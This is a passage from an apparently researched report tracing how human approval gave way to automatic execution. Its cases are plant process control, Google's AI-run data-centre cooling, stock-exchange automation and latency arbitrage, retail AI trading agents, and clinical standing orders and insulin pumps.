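The commercial case for direct digital control was that one computer could do the work of many controllers. With analogue equipment, a plant bought a controller for every loop, so 200 loops cost about twice as much as 100. A computer was expensive to begin with, but each further loop added little to the cost. Engineers could also change a control scheme by changing the code, without rewiring. After the Texas City trial, Monsanto and TRW's work yielded an estimated saving of $500 to $1,000 per loop on a 200-loop system, or $100,000 to $200,000 in all. One industry spokesman thought a computer might break even at about 50 loops.

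In 1970 Smith reported that this had been wrong. Programming had taken far more work than expected, and plants had also had to pay for back-up equipment. A computer failure disabled every control loop, whereas an analogue controller's failure disabled only one, so users demanded that the computer be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year. Kloch and Schoeffler thought existing machines fell short of this by a factor of about ten.

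Many plants dealt with the problem by keeping analogue controllers ready to take over. In many cases the back-up was a complete analogue system, which eliminated the hardware saving even if staff rarely had to use it. The established instrument makers strongly promoted this arrangement because, according to Bennett, it preserved their market. But the risk was real, and Smith explains that plants kept the back-up so that staff could run the plant if the computer failed completely.

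Supervisory control had less trouble with reliability, because the analogue controllers carried on at their last settings if the computer stopped. Its main obstacle was the lack of good mathematical models of plants, which the computer needed to predict the effects of different set points and choose the best ones. Phister and Grabbe (1957), in *Fitting the Digital Computer Into Process Control*, had already warned that engineers would need to know far more about each process than before. According to Smith, building a model typically took several engineers a year or more and could easily account for a quarter of a project's cost. Some firms installed the computer early to collect data for the model.

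The plants that would gain most from computer control were the most complex, which made them the hardest to model. In the early 1960s, attempts to have computers run plants as profitably as possible during start-ups and disturbances quickly failed for lack of accurate models. Even with an accurate model, the controller would have been too complex for the computers of the time.

Supervisory control also faced a legal obstacle, because Hughes Aircraft held a patent on using a digital computer to provide the set point for an analogue controller. By 1970 computer makers were negotiating licences. Despite these obstacles, supervisory control became the more common arrangement. Smith took the number of repeat orders as the best sign that it worked.

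The reliability problem eased when computers became cheap enough to use in large numbers. In 1975 the Japanese company Yokogawa introduced the distributed control system. Like the Port Arthur computer, it adjusted independent controllers. Cheaper microprocessors later let plants install spares.

### Planning ahead

An ordinary controller reacts to errors that have already happened, which works badly when a plant responds slowly. If extra steam takes ten minutes to warm a product, the controller sees no effect at first, keeps adding steam and overshoots. Model predictive control avoids this by forecasting the results of the moves it has already made and of those it might make next. At each step, the computer looks for the series of moves with the lowest total cost, typically of the form

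Σ(forecast − set point)² + λ·Σ(move)²

The first sum penalises missing the target, the second penalises abrupt moves, and λ sets the balance between them. The computer rules out any series of moves that it predicts would break a limit, such as a maximum pressure. It then makes only the first move, takes new measurements and plans again. Engineers at Shell developed one of the first industrial versions in the 1970s.

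Much of the profit comes from running closer to the limits. Suppose a reactor must stay below 500 pounds per square inch. If the pressure varies by 20 either way, the target can be no higher than 480. If better control cuts this to 5, the target can rise to 495. An operator could do the same in principle, but would have to track many interacting variables every minute.

Plant-wide optimisation adds another layer. A program checks the measurements against each other, updates its model of the plant and works out which targets would earn the most at current prices. In a fully closed loop, the program sends these targets to the predictive controllers, which pass set points to the ordinary controllers, which move the valves. In advisory mode, the program displays the targets and an operator types them in.

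It is hard to establish how often operators still typed in the set points themselves. Bennett says that some early systems adjusted set points and others advised operators, but gives no proportions, and neither does Pitt's longer history. Counting installations wouldn't settle the question, because the same software can run in either mode and an operator can switch between them. A plant's own records of the time spent in each mode would be much better evidence.

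By the earlier inequality, human approval should last longest at this top layer, because the best targets may stay much the same for hours and a bad one can affect the whole plant. This roughly matches the order in which the layers became automatic, with valve movements first, then set points, and plant-wide targets last. But the layers also differ in how hard they are to model, which could have produced the same order even if delay hadn't mattered.

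### Google's data centres

Within about two years, Google went from using software to advise its data centre operators on cooling to letting the software control the cooling directly, and it published its reasons. Servers produce a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. The best settings depend on the weather, the load on the servers and how the machines affect one another.

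In the first stage, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending actions that would break operating limits.

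*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a test at a live data centre in which staff turned the recommendations on and later off again. Energy used for cooling fell by 40%, which cut PUE overhead (the amount above 1.0) by 15%. A PUE of 1.20 would fall to 1.17. Operators still vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves, although the company's graph labels this period "ML Control".

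The second stage removed that step. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the idea came from the company's operators. They had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In the earlier inequality, c, the human attention required, had become too high. The new system took readings and chose actions every five minutes.

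Google replaced the check on each action with limits that applied to every action. The AI discarded any action it wasn't confident about and tested the rest against the operators' safety rules. The local control system then checked the instructions again before carrying them out. If the AI broke a safety limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, and ordinary rules were ready to run the cooling if the AI had to stop. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

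Operators could override the AI or switch it off at any time, so the company describes them as "always in control". But they no longer approved the AI's decisions and could only veto them.

Savings from direct control rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. The 40% saving announced for the advisory system is not directly comparable with this 30%, because the 40% came from a test at one site, while the 30% was an average over a year, measured against past performance and under tighter limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 engineering paper, notes that other researchers criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

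*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, better-designed trial of a related system at a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the plant's usual rule-based controller alternated days so that both faced similar weather. Under the AI, cooling used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

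Every five minutes, this system considered 100,000 possible actions and rejected those likely to break any of 24 limits. Luo and colleagues call its outputs "recommendations", but the building's control system accepted them automatically after its own safety checks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI handed control back to the usual rules when no available action was safe.

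Neither Google's reports nor this trial compared the same recommendations with and without a person to carry them out. Operators could easily test this by entering the recommended settings by hand on some days and letting the computer enter them on others. The test would show how much energy automatic execution itself saves and how often operators reject a recommendation for good reason.

AI has since run cooling at other data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* cites a 2025 report of 14–21% energy savings at a working data centre, achieved by a controller trained on records of past operation. But most research still hasn't been tested in a real plant. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had used only simulations, while five had been tested on physical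 hardware or in a working facility. They worked from abstracts, so the counts are approximate. They also warn that simulations can overstate savings by simplifying how a building's load varies, so poor models of the plant are still a problem, as they were at Port Arthur more than sixty years ago.

### Did managers want control over workers?

In *Forces of Production* (1984), a study of machine tools in the United States, the historian David Noble gave an explanation other than yield, speed or the effort of following advice. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate a tool such as a milling machine. With "record-playback", a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements and then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer specified the movements as numbers, usually in an office away from the machine. Noble argued that managers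 preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions about the work away from machinists.

The closest thing to record-playback in a chemical plant was the printed operating guide, since it left the decision with the operator. Phister argued that conditions changed too fast for guides, and the eight-minute adjustments at Luling support this. Phister was also trying to persuade companies to buy, and would have had good reason to mention reducing operators' power or numbers if managers wanted that. Phister instead wrote that the main justification "must come from improved process operation". Under direct digital control, operators could still override the computer and change its set points, which would be odd if the aim was to take power away from them.

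Some evidence points the other way. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer's memoir, describes a paper mill that had to add an operator whenever its computer was down, so the computer was evidently doing part of somebody's job. Smith recommended supervisory control for plants so complex that operators struggled to make correct decisions consistently, which a sceptic could read as an implicit argument for taking those decisions away from them.

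But the memoir is evidence only of a wish to save on wages, which is a different motive from wanting control over workers. Employment figures wouldn't separate the two motives either. After three decades of studies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological change and employment* (1987) found even the link between technology and jobs "by no means clear".

Pitt tells a story that suggests operators had lost much of their control before digital computers arrived. In 1951 the government of an Asian country asked the American designers of a new refinery to remove most of its automatic controls, so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and turning valves. The designers replied that a refinery could no longer run that way.

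At Google, the operators reportedly asked for the change because it spared them work. That is hard to reconcile with Noble's explanation, that managers automate to control workers, though the report comes from the operators' employer. Overall, yield and speed explain the plant computers better. Noble may still be right about machine tools, where managers had a real choice between two ways of automating the same job.

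### What the plant archives leave out

Most of these accounts come from people who built or sold the systems. Phister and Laspe worked for TRW. The best-known history of the early installations is *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995). According to a profile in the trade magazine Control Global, Thomas Stout had worked on Port Arthur for TRW. Theodore Williams had been at Monsanto. Both knew the work first-hand, but their reputations were also tied to its success.

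Accounts differ even on basic facts. Bennett gives Port Arthur 14 outputs, while Pitt says its computer adjusted 19 parameters. For Fleetwood, Pitt counts 209 inputs and 90 valves, while Bennett counts 224 inputs and 98 loops. Bennett says the Fleetwood system ran for three years, but the Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* dates the installation from 1962 to 1969. Some sources may be counting different things, such as equipment installed and equipment in use. The dates of the hand-overs are better established than the details of what each computer did.

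Published accounts give failures much less space than successes. Smith mentions "a few outright failures" in the first decade of computer control but doesn't name them. A company that spent $250,000 on a computer and then went back to manual set points had little reason to publish an article about it.

The plant archives contain almost nothing about the operators. Engineers recorded how many valves a computer could move, but seldom how often operators switched it off, or why. Operators' logbooks and union grievance files might contain that information. They might also show whether operators who received printed advice made decisions themselves or just copied the numbers to the controls.

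## Market data: how trading signals became automatic orders

A stock trade requires a decision to send an order and a decision at the exchange to accept it. People once made both decisions, and computers took them over separately. The effects of automation are easier to measure here than in chemical plants, because exchanges record every order and have sometimes introduced a new system in some stocks months before others.

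### Peterffy's typing machine

By 1977 Thomas Peterffy, a programmer, had found a way to calculate what stock options should cost. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on a later date. Traders still shouted their orders in a pit, so they could use the computer only for advice. According to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down*, Peterffy first carried binders of printouts to the floor to guide each purchase and sale. That was too slow, so he and some engineers built early tablet computers. The tablets made the advice quicker to use, but a person still had to make each trade.

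Peterffy's team automated its orders in 1987 on Nasdaq, an electronic market with no floor, where traders typed orders into a terminal. The team wired the terminal to its own computer, which chose the trades and sent them without anyone approving them. A Nasdaq official noticed the number of trades, came to look, and ruled that all orders had to go through the keyboard. The team had a week to comply, so it built a machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys. Peterffy recalls in Kestenbaum's *'We Built A Robot That Types'* that the machine typed so fast it sounded like a machine gun.

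Nasdaq's rule required a keyboard but did not require a person to type on it. The wired terminal and the typing machine were equally automatic, since both kept trading if Peterffy's staff did nothing. If the rule was meant to keep people involved, it failed, though it may simply have been written when nobody imagined a machine using a keyboard. Exchanges began to let customers connect their computers directly in the 1990s. This account relies on Peterffy's own recollection, which is better evidence of why one trader automated (printouts and typing were slow) than of how common such systems were.

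### Automatic execution at the exchanges

Dealers made the other decision. A market maker is a dealer that posts a price to buy a stock and a slightly higher price to sell it. It makes money from the gap between the two prices, called the spread. When a customer's order arrived, the dealer could accept it, or hesitate and change the price.

Nasdaq opened in 1971 as a screen of dealers' prices, replacing printed sheets that were always out of date. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* explains that the system could have been more ambitious, but smaller brokers feared narrower spreads and New York Stock Exchange members feared losing business. Nasdaq added automatic trading only in 1984. Its Small Order Execution System handled orders of fewer than 1,000 shares in 25 stocks, and market makers could choose whether to take part.

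Between 13 and 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 31%. Many market makers pulled out of the small-order system and stopped answering their telephones, so small investors couldn't sell. From 1988 every market maker had to use an improved version of the system.

Although accidents can bring back human approval, this one led to more automation because much of the harm to small investors came from dealers who wouldn't trade. Compulsory execution also led day traders, nicknamed "SOES Bandits" after the system's initials, to trade against market makers who were slow to update their prices. Because dealers could no longer refuse orders, they had to update their prices before orders arrived to avoid trading at outdated ones.

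The NYSE kept human approval for longer. In each stock, a member called the specialist ran the auction and executed every trade by hand. In 1976 the exchange introduced DOT, an electronic system that carried orders to the floor. It began with 100-share market orders, which trade at the best available price. The exchange later added larger orders and limit orders, which set the worst price the customer will accept, and renamed the system SuperDOT in 1984. The system delivered orders automatically, but the specialist still had to execute them.

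| System | Year | What the computer did | If the dealer did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT (NYSE) | 1976 | Carried orders to the specialist | No trade |
| Small Order Execution System (Nasdaq) | 1984 | Executed small orders at posted prices | The trade went ahead if the dealer had joined |
| First automatic execution (NYSE) | 2000 | Executed specially marked limit orders of up to 1,099 shares | The trade went ahead |
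| Hybrid Market (NYSE) | 2006–07 | Executed most orders of up to one million shares | The trade went ahead |

The last two rows differ mainly in how orders were handled by default. From 2000, customers could get automatic execution if they marked an order for it, and every other order went to the auction. In the Hybrid Market, orders that could trade immediately did so automatically unless the customer asked for the auction.

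The NYSE said it made the change because some customers wanted speed, trading volume kept growing, and a new federal rule favoured automatic markets. Under that rule, traders elsewhere could ignore a better price on the NYSE unless the exchange offered to fill orders at that price automatically. The SEC Historical Society puts the average NYSE trade at 14 seconds in 2005, against a second or less on electronic markets. Dan Labovitz recalled in Markets Media, a trade publication, that management saw "no way clerks could type 20 strokes per second". The change still took over two years and many rule filings.

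### Two natural experiments

Before 2003, the specialist also had to publish the new best available price whenever an order changed it. Clerks typed these updates from open to close and barely kept up. If an electronic order changed the price and the specialist didn't react within 30 seconds, the software published the new price anyway, so by the inaction test this task was already automatic. In 2003 the NYSE introduced "autoquote" software, which published each change without the wait.

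The exchange introduced autoquote in six active stocks on 29 January 2003, in more than 200 others over the next two months, and in the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the staggered dates to compare stocks that had autoquote with stocks that didn't yet have it, which removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market. Their sample covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. They couldn't see which orders came from computers, so they measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to the value of shares traded.

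Traders' algorithms now learned of price changes sooner, and message traffic rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of stocks. In large companies' stocks, the extra algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly because those posting prices lost less to better-informed traders. In the largest stocks, these losses made up about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the cost of a trade, and a typical increase in algorithmic trading cut them by about 1.2 basis points. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that algorithms cancel outdated prices that a person would leave in place. The firms posting prices also kept more revenue per trade, perhaps because few of them had good algorithms yet.

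The study found no clear effect in smaller stocks. This may be mainly because most of them got autoquote on the last day of the rollout, which left few dates to compare.

The Hybrid Market provided a second test. The NYSE activated it stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007, and the time to execute a market order fell from ten seconds to less than one. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, matched 500 NYSE stocks with 500 Nasdaq stocks of similar size and price and compared the 20 trading days before each activation with the 20 days after. The share of volume traded by people on the floor fell from 15% to 11%.

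This time trading became more expensive. The average spread that traders actually paid rose from 5.56 to 6.09 basis points, or almost 10%, excluding the smallest fifth of companies, where the effect was unclear. Buying $10,000 of shares and selling them again would have cost about $6.09 instead of $5.56. The biggest companies had the largest proportional increase, about 16%.

The reason is a problem that economists call adverse selection: the people keenest to trade at a posted price are often those who know it is wrong. Suppose news changes a share's value by 10 cents, and a fraction q of orders come from traders who know this before the dealer does. The dealer earns half the spread, s, on every other order, but loses 10 − s cents on each informed one. The dealer breaks even when

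(1 − q)·s = q·(10 − s)

which simplifies to s = 10q. If one order in ten is informed, the dealer must charge 1 cent. If 15% are, the charge rises to 1.5 cents, and customers who know nothing special pay it too.

Under the old auction, a specialist had several seconds to react to an order. The Hybrid Market removed most of that time, and Hendershott and Moulton found signs that people on the floor could no longer avoid informed electronic orders. Floor traders had also dealt with one another every day and could punish anyone who took advantage. Before the change, trades between them moved prices less than purely electronic trades did. Afterwards they moved prices more, which suggests that cooperation among floor traders had weakened.

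Faster informed trading also has the benefit of carrying news into prices sooner. In the published version of their study, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011), Hendershott and Moulton concluded that prices became less noisy and more efficient. Their 2007 draft had leaned toward the opposite conclusion because the range of prices within five minutes widened. Both versions found that spreads rose, so that finding is more reliable.

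The NYSE's early figures looked better, but they had no comparison group, and spreads in Nasdaq stocks were also narrowing at the time. Investment Executive, a trade newspaper, reported that in the first 109 stocks the share of trades executed automatically rose from 29% to 91%, while the quoted spread fell from 16.23 to 14.16 basis points.

Autoquote and the Hybrid Market both replaced manual work with software, but autoquote narrowed spreads while the Hybrid Market widened them. A likely explanation is that autoquote mostly helped traders keep their posted prices current, while the Hybrid Market mostly helped others trade against those prices before they changed.

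### The latency race

Once execution is automatic, anyone who posts a price has to cancel it when it becomes out of date, or "stale", before a faster trader trades against it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) showed that this creates a race even when everyone learns the news at the same moment. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) summarise the mechanism in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one by one. If a share-index contract jumps in Chicago, the prices of related shares and funds around the world become stale. Traders who posted those prices try to cancel them while others try to trade against them, and whichever message the exchange processes first takes effect.

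Suppose five firms are equally fast and one of them has posted a stale price. All five react at once, so that firm has a one-in-five chance of cancelling the price before a rival trades on it, even though it is as quick and well informed as the others. A slower firm would be too late every time, so it has to charge a wider spread, stop posting prices or buy faster equipment. If all five firms pay to double their speed, the odds are still one in five.

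People are too slow to approve orders in such a race. Aquilina and colleagues put the usual winning margin at five to ten millionths of a second. If a person needs a quarter of a second to press a key, that is at least 25,000 times as long. A firm that required approval before cancelling an order would lose money whenever prices jumped, and one that required it before trading at a stale price would never win.

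Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races, because a failed attempt to trade or cancel leaves the list of orders unchanged. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include the failures. The records cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They contain 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

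The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for roughly 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, or a little over £1,000 per stock per day, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second. Six firms won 82% of races. In about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win.

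These figures are strong evidence that latency arbitrage, the economists' name for this kind of trading, is widespread, which an industry lobbyist had called "a myth". But the cost to any one investor is small. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that eliminating them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Their global estimate of about $5 billion a year is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange.

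Fast trading may also do some good. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) linked it on Nasdaq to more shares on offer at posted prices and less short-term volatility, and concluded that it need not harm long-term investors. But most of the fall in trading costs seems to date from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, when computers were replacing people and before firms competed over microseconds. Peterffy, who profited from that earlier change, sees "absolutely no social value" in saving three milliseconds on an order.

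### What slowed the change, and what people still did

Exchange members had money at stake in the old arrangements, and their objections limited Nasdaq's first system. An NYSE rule also kept trading in NYSE-listed stocks off Nasdaq. Members influenced how the NYSE itself automated, too. Under the Hybrid Market, specialists could run their own algorithms, subject to rules that copied their manual powers, and floor brokers could place hidden orders electronically. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study of the exchange from 2003 to 2012, argues that this design preserved the market's social structure and made it more resilient. The rise in spreads after 2006 gives the members some support, because it suggests that the floor was useful as well as profitable.

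Some exchanges later slowed trading on purpose. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to reprice some waiting orders before a fast trader can reach them. In early 2017, its adverse selection in the shares of small and medium-sized companies was among the lowest of American exchanges. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and match them all at one price, so that firms would compete on price more than speed. Neither reform would restore human approval of orders, since a person can't review an order in 350 microseconds or a tenth of a second.

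Trading in rarely traded securities was slower to automate for economic reasons. An algorithm costs a lot to develop and little to run, so it pays off first where there are many trades. Many corporate bonds go days without a trade. This leaves the computer few recent prices to learn from, and a dealer who quotes only on request has no standing price that a faster firm could trade on before the dealer updates it. By the earlier inequality, human approval should last longer in such a market, because delay costs little and a pricing mistake on a large bond order can cost a lot.

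People also kept several jobs in the fast markets. On the NYSE, specialists still ran the opening and closing auctions by hand after the Hybrid Market began. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange suspended automatic execution and returned the stock to the auction. These suspensions were rare, and automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time right after the launch.

Large investors automated only part of their work. A pension fund manager who wanted 30,000 IBM shares might once have hired a floor broker to buy a few at a time through the day to avoid pushing up the price. An algorithm now chooses the timing, size and price of each small order, but the manager still decides to buy IBM. Staff at trading firms write the algorithms, set their limits and watch for faults. The 2010 Flash Crash, Knight Capital's software failure in 2012 and Citigroup's mistaken order in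 2022 made the importance of this work obvious.

### Did firms want speed or lower wages?

Market data can't show why a firm removed its traders. A bank that replaced ten traders with a program to save on salaries would leave the same order records as one that did so to trade faster than its competitors. The jump in messages after autoquote shows that traders responded to faster information, but not whether they also hoped to employ fewer people. NYSE member firms cut floor staff when the Hybrid Market arrived, but this could have been a purpose of the change or just a result.

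Comparing stocks by rollout date can't show which of the NYSE's motives mattered most, because every stock faced the same rivals, growth in volume and federal rule. The exchange's public reasons are plausible, but they were also the reasons most likely to please customers and regulators. Budgets, staffing plans and internal memos from the time would be better evidence.

Speed is still the strongest explanation for why firms in the latency race automated, because human traders would have been too slow even if they had worked for free. It explains much less about automation in slower kinds of trading.

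### AI agents at retail brokers

In 2026 retail brokers began to let AI agents place customers' orders. On 27 May Robinhood (2026), an American broker, announced that customers could connect outside agents to a separate account holding only the money they chose to put in it. The agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but Robinhood's support page *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale, because the agent places the order and the customer gets a notification after each trade. The customer can then disconnect the agent, which prevents further trades but doesn't undo the last one.

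Early use was cautious. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, out of a customer base of 27.7 million, and mostly used them to experiment. Some customers seemed more interested in research than in trading.

In late September Robinhood released trading agents that need no technical skill to set up. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get access, and that more than 150,000 had already opened agent accounts with the earlier tool. Roberts also reported that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is an average of up to 200 times a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data as well as trades.

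Roberts describes confirmation as opt-in, but Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that trade approvals are on by default. Customers can turn them off, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). The product therefore starts as decision support and becomes automated execution when a customer turns approvals off.

Peterffy's company, Interactive Brokers, went through the same two stages within months. *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (Praissman, 2026), posted on 8 June, explained how clients could link an AI model to their accounts. At that stage, the AI's instructions went to a separate tab and the client had to submit them, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. On 21 October, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorise an AI to monitor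 more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and submit trades that met the client's criteria. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) confirmed that clients no longer had to approve each trade.

These agents are far too slow to compete on speed, and if prices jump while an agent's limit order is standing, a faster firm can trade against it at the old price. They appeal to customers because they save attention. Robinhood suggests having an agent check the market every morning, or run a strategy overnight "while you sleep". Requiring approval would defeat the purpose of the overnight strategy, because the customer would have to wake up to give it.

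The question of who pays for a bad trade is less settled than brokers' terms suggest. Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for every order their agents place, and the company maintains that hosting an agent isn't financial advice. Roberts considers the legal position unclear, and Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, about investor protection. If the terms are enforceable, a broker risks little by letting customers turn approvals off. Customers bear the losses and have to decide whether to turn approvals off, usually without knowing how often the agent is wrong.

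## Clinical trials: from reminders to standing orders and automatic insulin

Medical researchers can measure the effect of handing decisions to a computer more directly than anyone can in a chemical plant or on a stock exchange, because they can randomly assign patients to a computer that advises the doctor or to one that acts without the doctor. A vaccination trial that began in 1998 did almost exactly this, after more than twenty years of research on computer reminders.

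### Reminders and standing orders

*Protocol-Based Computer Reminders, the Quality of Care and the Non-Perfectability of Man* (McDonald, 1976) tested whether a computer could help doctors catch things they would otherwise miss. The computer applied 390 rules to patients' records, most of them about conditions that drugs treat or cause. For example, it might point out that a patient's blood pressure was still high. Nine doctors worked with the suggestions for part of the study and without them for the rest. They acted on 51% of 327 events when the computer pointed them out, and on 22% of 385 events when it didn't.

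McDonald concluded that many of the errors came from people's limited ability to process data, which more training would not fix. But the same limits apply to reading reminders, and even with reminders the doctors did not respond to about half of the events.

McDonald also co-authored the two later trials. Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2001), in *A computerized reminder system to increase the use of preventive care*, studied 6,371 hospital patients over 18 months. The computer identified 54% of them as eligible for at least one of four preventive treatments that the admitting doctor hadn't ordered. Only one of the two groups of doctors saw reminders while entering orders. With reminders, doctors ordered vaccines for between a third and a half of eligible patients, compared with almost none without them. Reminders had less effect on orders for aspirin and for heparin, which prevents blood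 clots, because doctors already ordered those more often.

*Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders to increase influenza and pneumococcal* (Dexter, Perkins and colleagues, 2004) randomised 3,777 general medicine patients discharged from six wards of a public teaching hospital between November 1998 and December 1999. In both groups, the computer identified patients eligible for a vaccine. In one group, it showed the doctor a reminder with the order already written, and the doctor had to place it. In the other, it sent a standing order directly to a nurse when the patient was about to leave, and no doctor had to sign it.

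| Treatment | No reminder | Reminder to the doctor | Standing order to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2001 trial: doctor ordered it** | | | |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 0.8% | 35.8% | – |
| Influenza vaccine | 1.0% | 51.4% | – |
| Heparin | 18.9% | 32.2% | – |
| Aspirin at discharge | 27.6% | 36.4% | – |
| **2004 trial: patient received it** | | | |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | – | 31% | 51% |
| Influenza vaccine | – | 30% | 42% |

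The 2004 trial counted vaccines given, while the other trial counted vaccines ordered, which patients may not receive before leaving hospital. In the 2004 trial, standing orders led to one more influenza vaccination for every eight eligible patients and one more pneumococcal vaccination for every five.

In terms of the earlier inequality, most of the loss from requiring approval came from good actions that the doctor failed to approve. If the standing-order group shows how many patients would have been vaccinated without this requirement, requiring approval prevented 29% of the possible influenza vaccinations (12 of 42) and 39% of the pneumococcal ones (20 of 51). The doctors probably had no objection to most of these. They were busy with whatever had brought the patient to hospital.

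The process was automatic only from the doctor's point of view. The computer chose the action, and the order went out even if the doctor did nothing. A nurse still had to screen the patient for reasons not to vaccinate, ask for consent and give the vaccine.

Besides dropping the need for approval, the trial changed who received the message and when. Nurses may also be better than doctors at giving vaccines to patients who are about to go home. A third group, in which nurses got the order but needed a doctor's signature, would have separated these effects. Without one, the 12 and 20 points measure their combined effect.

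### Overridden alerts and unused standing orders

Hospitals mostly kept using decision support to advise doctors, usually through alerts that interrupt them while they are prescribing, for example to warn that two drugs interact. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

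Weingart, Toth and colleagues (2003), in *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care*, found that doctors at five practices overrode 91% of allergy alerts and 89% of alerts about serious interactions. These overrides were not necessarily negligent, since reviewers judged more than a third of the alerts inappropriate. Doctors were far more likely to override an alert on a renewal than on a new prescription, which makes sense if the patient has already taken both drugs for years without trouble.

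*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) shows that two kinds of alert can have similar override rates but differ widely in how often the overrides are appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of alerts about allergies and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers who checked samples of these decisions considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. At those rates, doctors wrongly overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts.

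One answer is to have the computer block the order. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tried this with the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, which are dangerous together, in a trial that randomised 1,981 clinicians. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* reports that clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the blocking alerts, compared with 14% of the usual warnings. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Getting round a mistaken block takes longer than clicking past a mistaken warning, and for some patients the delay can matter.

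Standing orders for vaccines carry much less risk, but most doctors didn't use them. Albert, Nowalk and colleagues (2012), in *Standing Orders for Influenza and Pneumococcal Polysaccharide Vaccination*, surveyed a national sample of 880 American primary care doctors in 2009, five years after the second Dexter trial. Only 23% consistently used standing orders for both vaccines, 20% used them for influenza alone, and 57% used them for neither.

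Doctors who used standing orders for both were more likely to know the official recommendations and to believe that standing orders work. They also tended to have electronic records, good teamwork, a colleague who championed vaccination, and nurses rather than only medical assistants. A survey can't show which of these mattered most, because a well-run practice probably has several of them at once. Still, they suggest that the main obstacle was organisation, since a standing order needs somebody qualified to act on it, and a practice without nurses had nobody to take over the doctor's part.

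### Insulin pumps

In diabetes care, the patient usually approves each action. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over years, and too much can make a person unconscious within hours. A pump supplies a steady background dose through the skin, and the patient adds doses for meals. Device makers automated this work in stages.

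| Stage | What the system does | If the patient does nothing | What the patient still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose alarm | Warns of low or high glucose | Insulin continues as before | Chooses every dose |
| Suspending pump | Stops insulin when glucose is low | Insulin stops for up to two hours | Chooses every dose and restarts early if needed |
| Hybrid closed loop | Adjusts background insulin and adds some corrections | The dose changes | Enters meals |
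| Full closed loop | Covers meals too | The dose changes | Looks after the equipment and treats lows |

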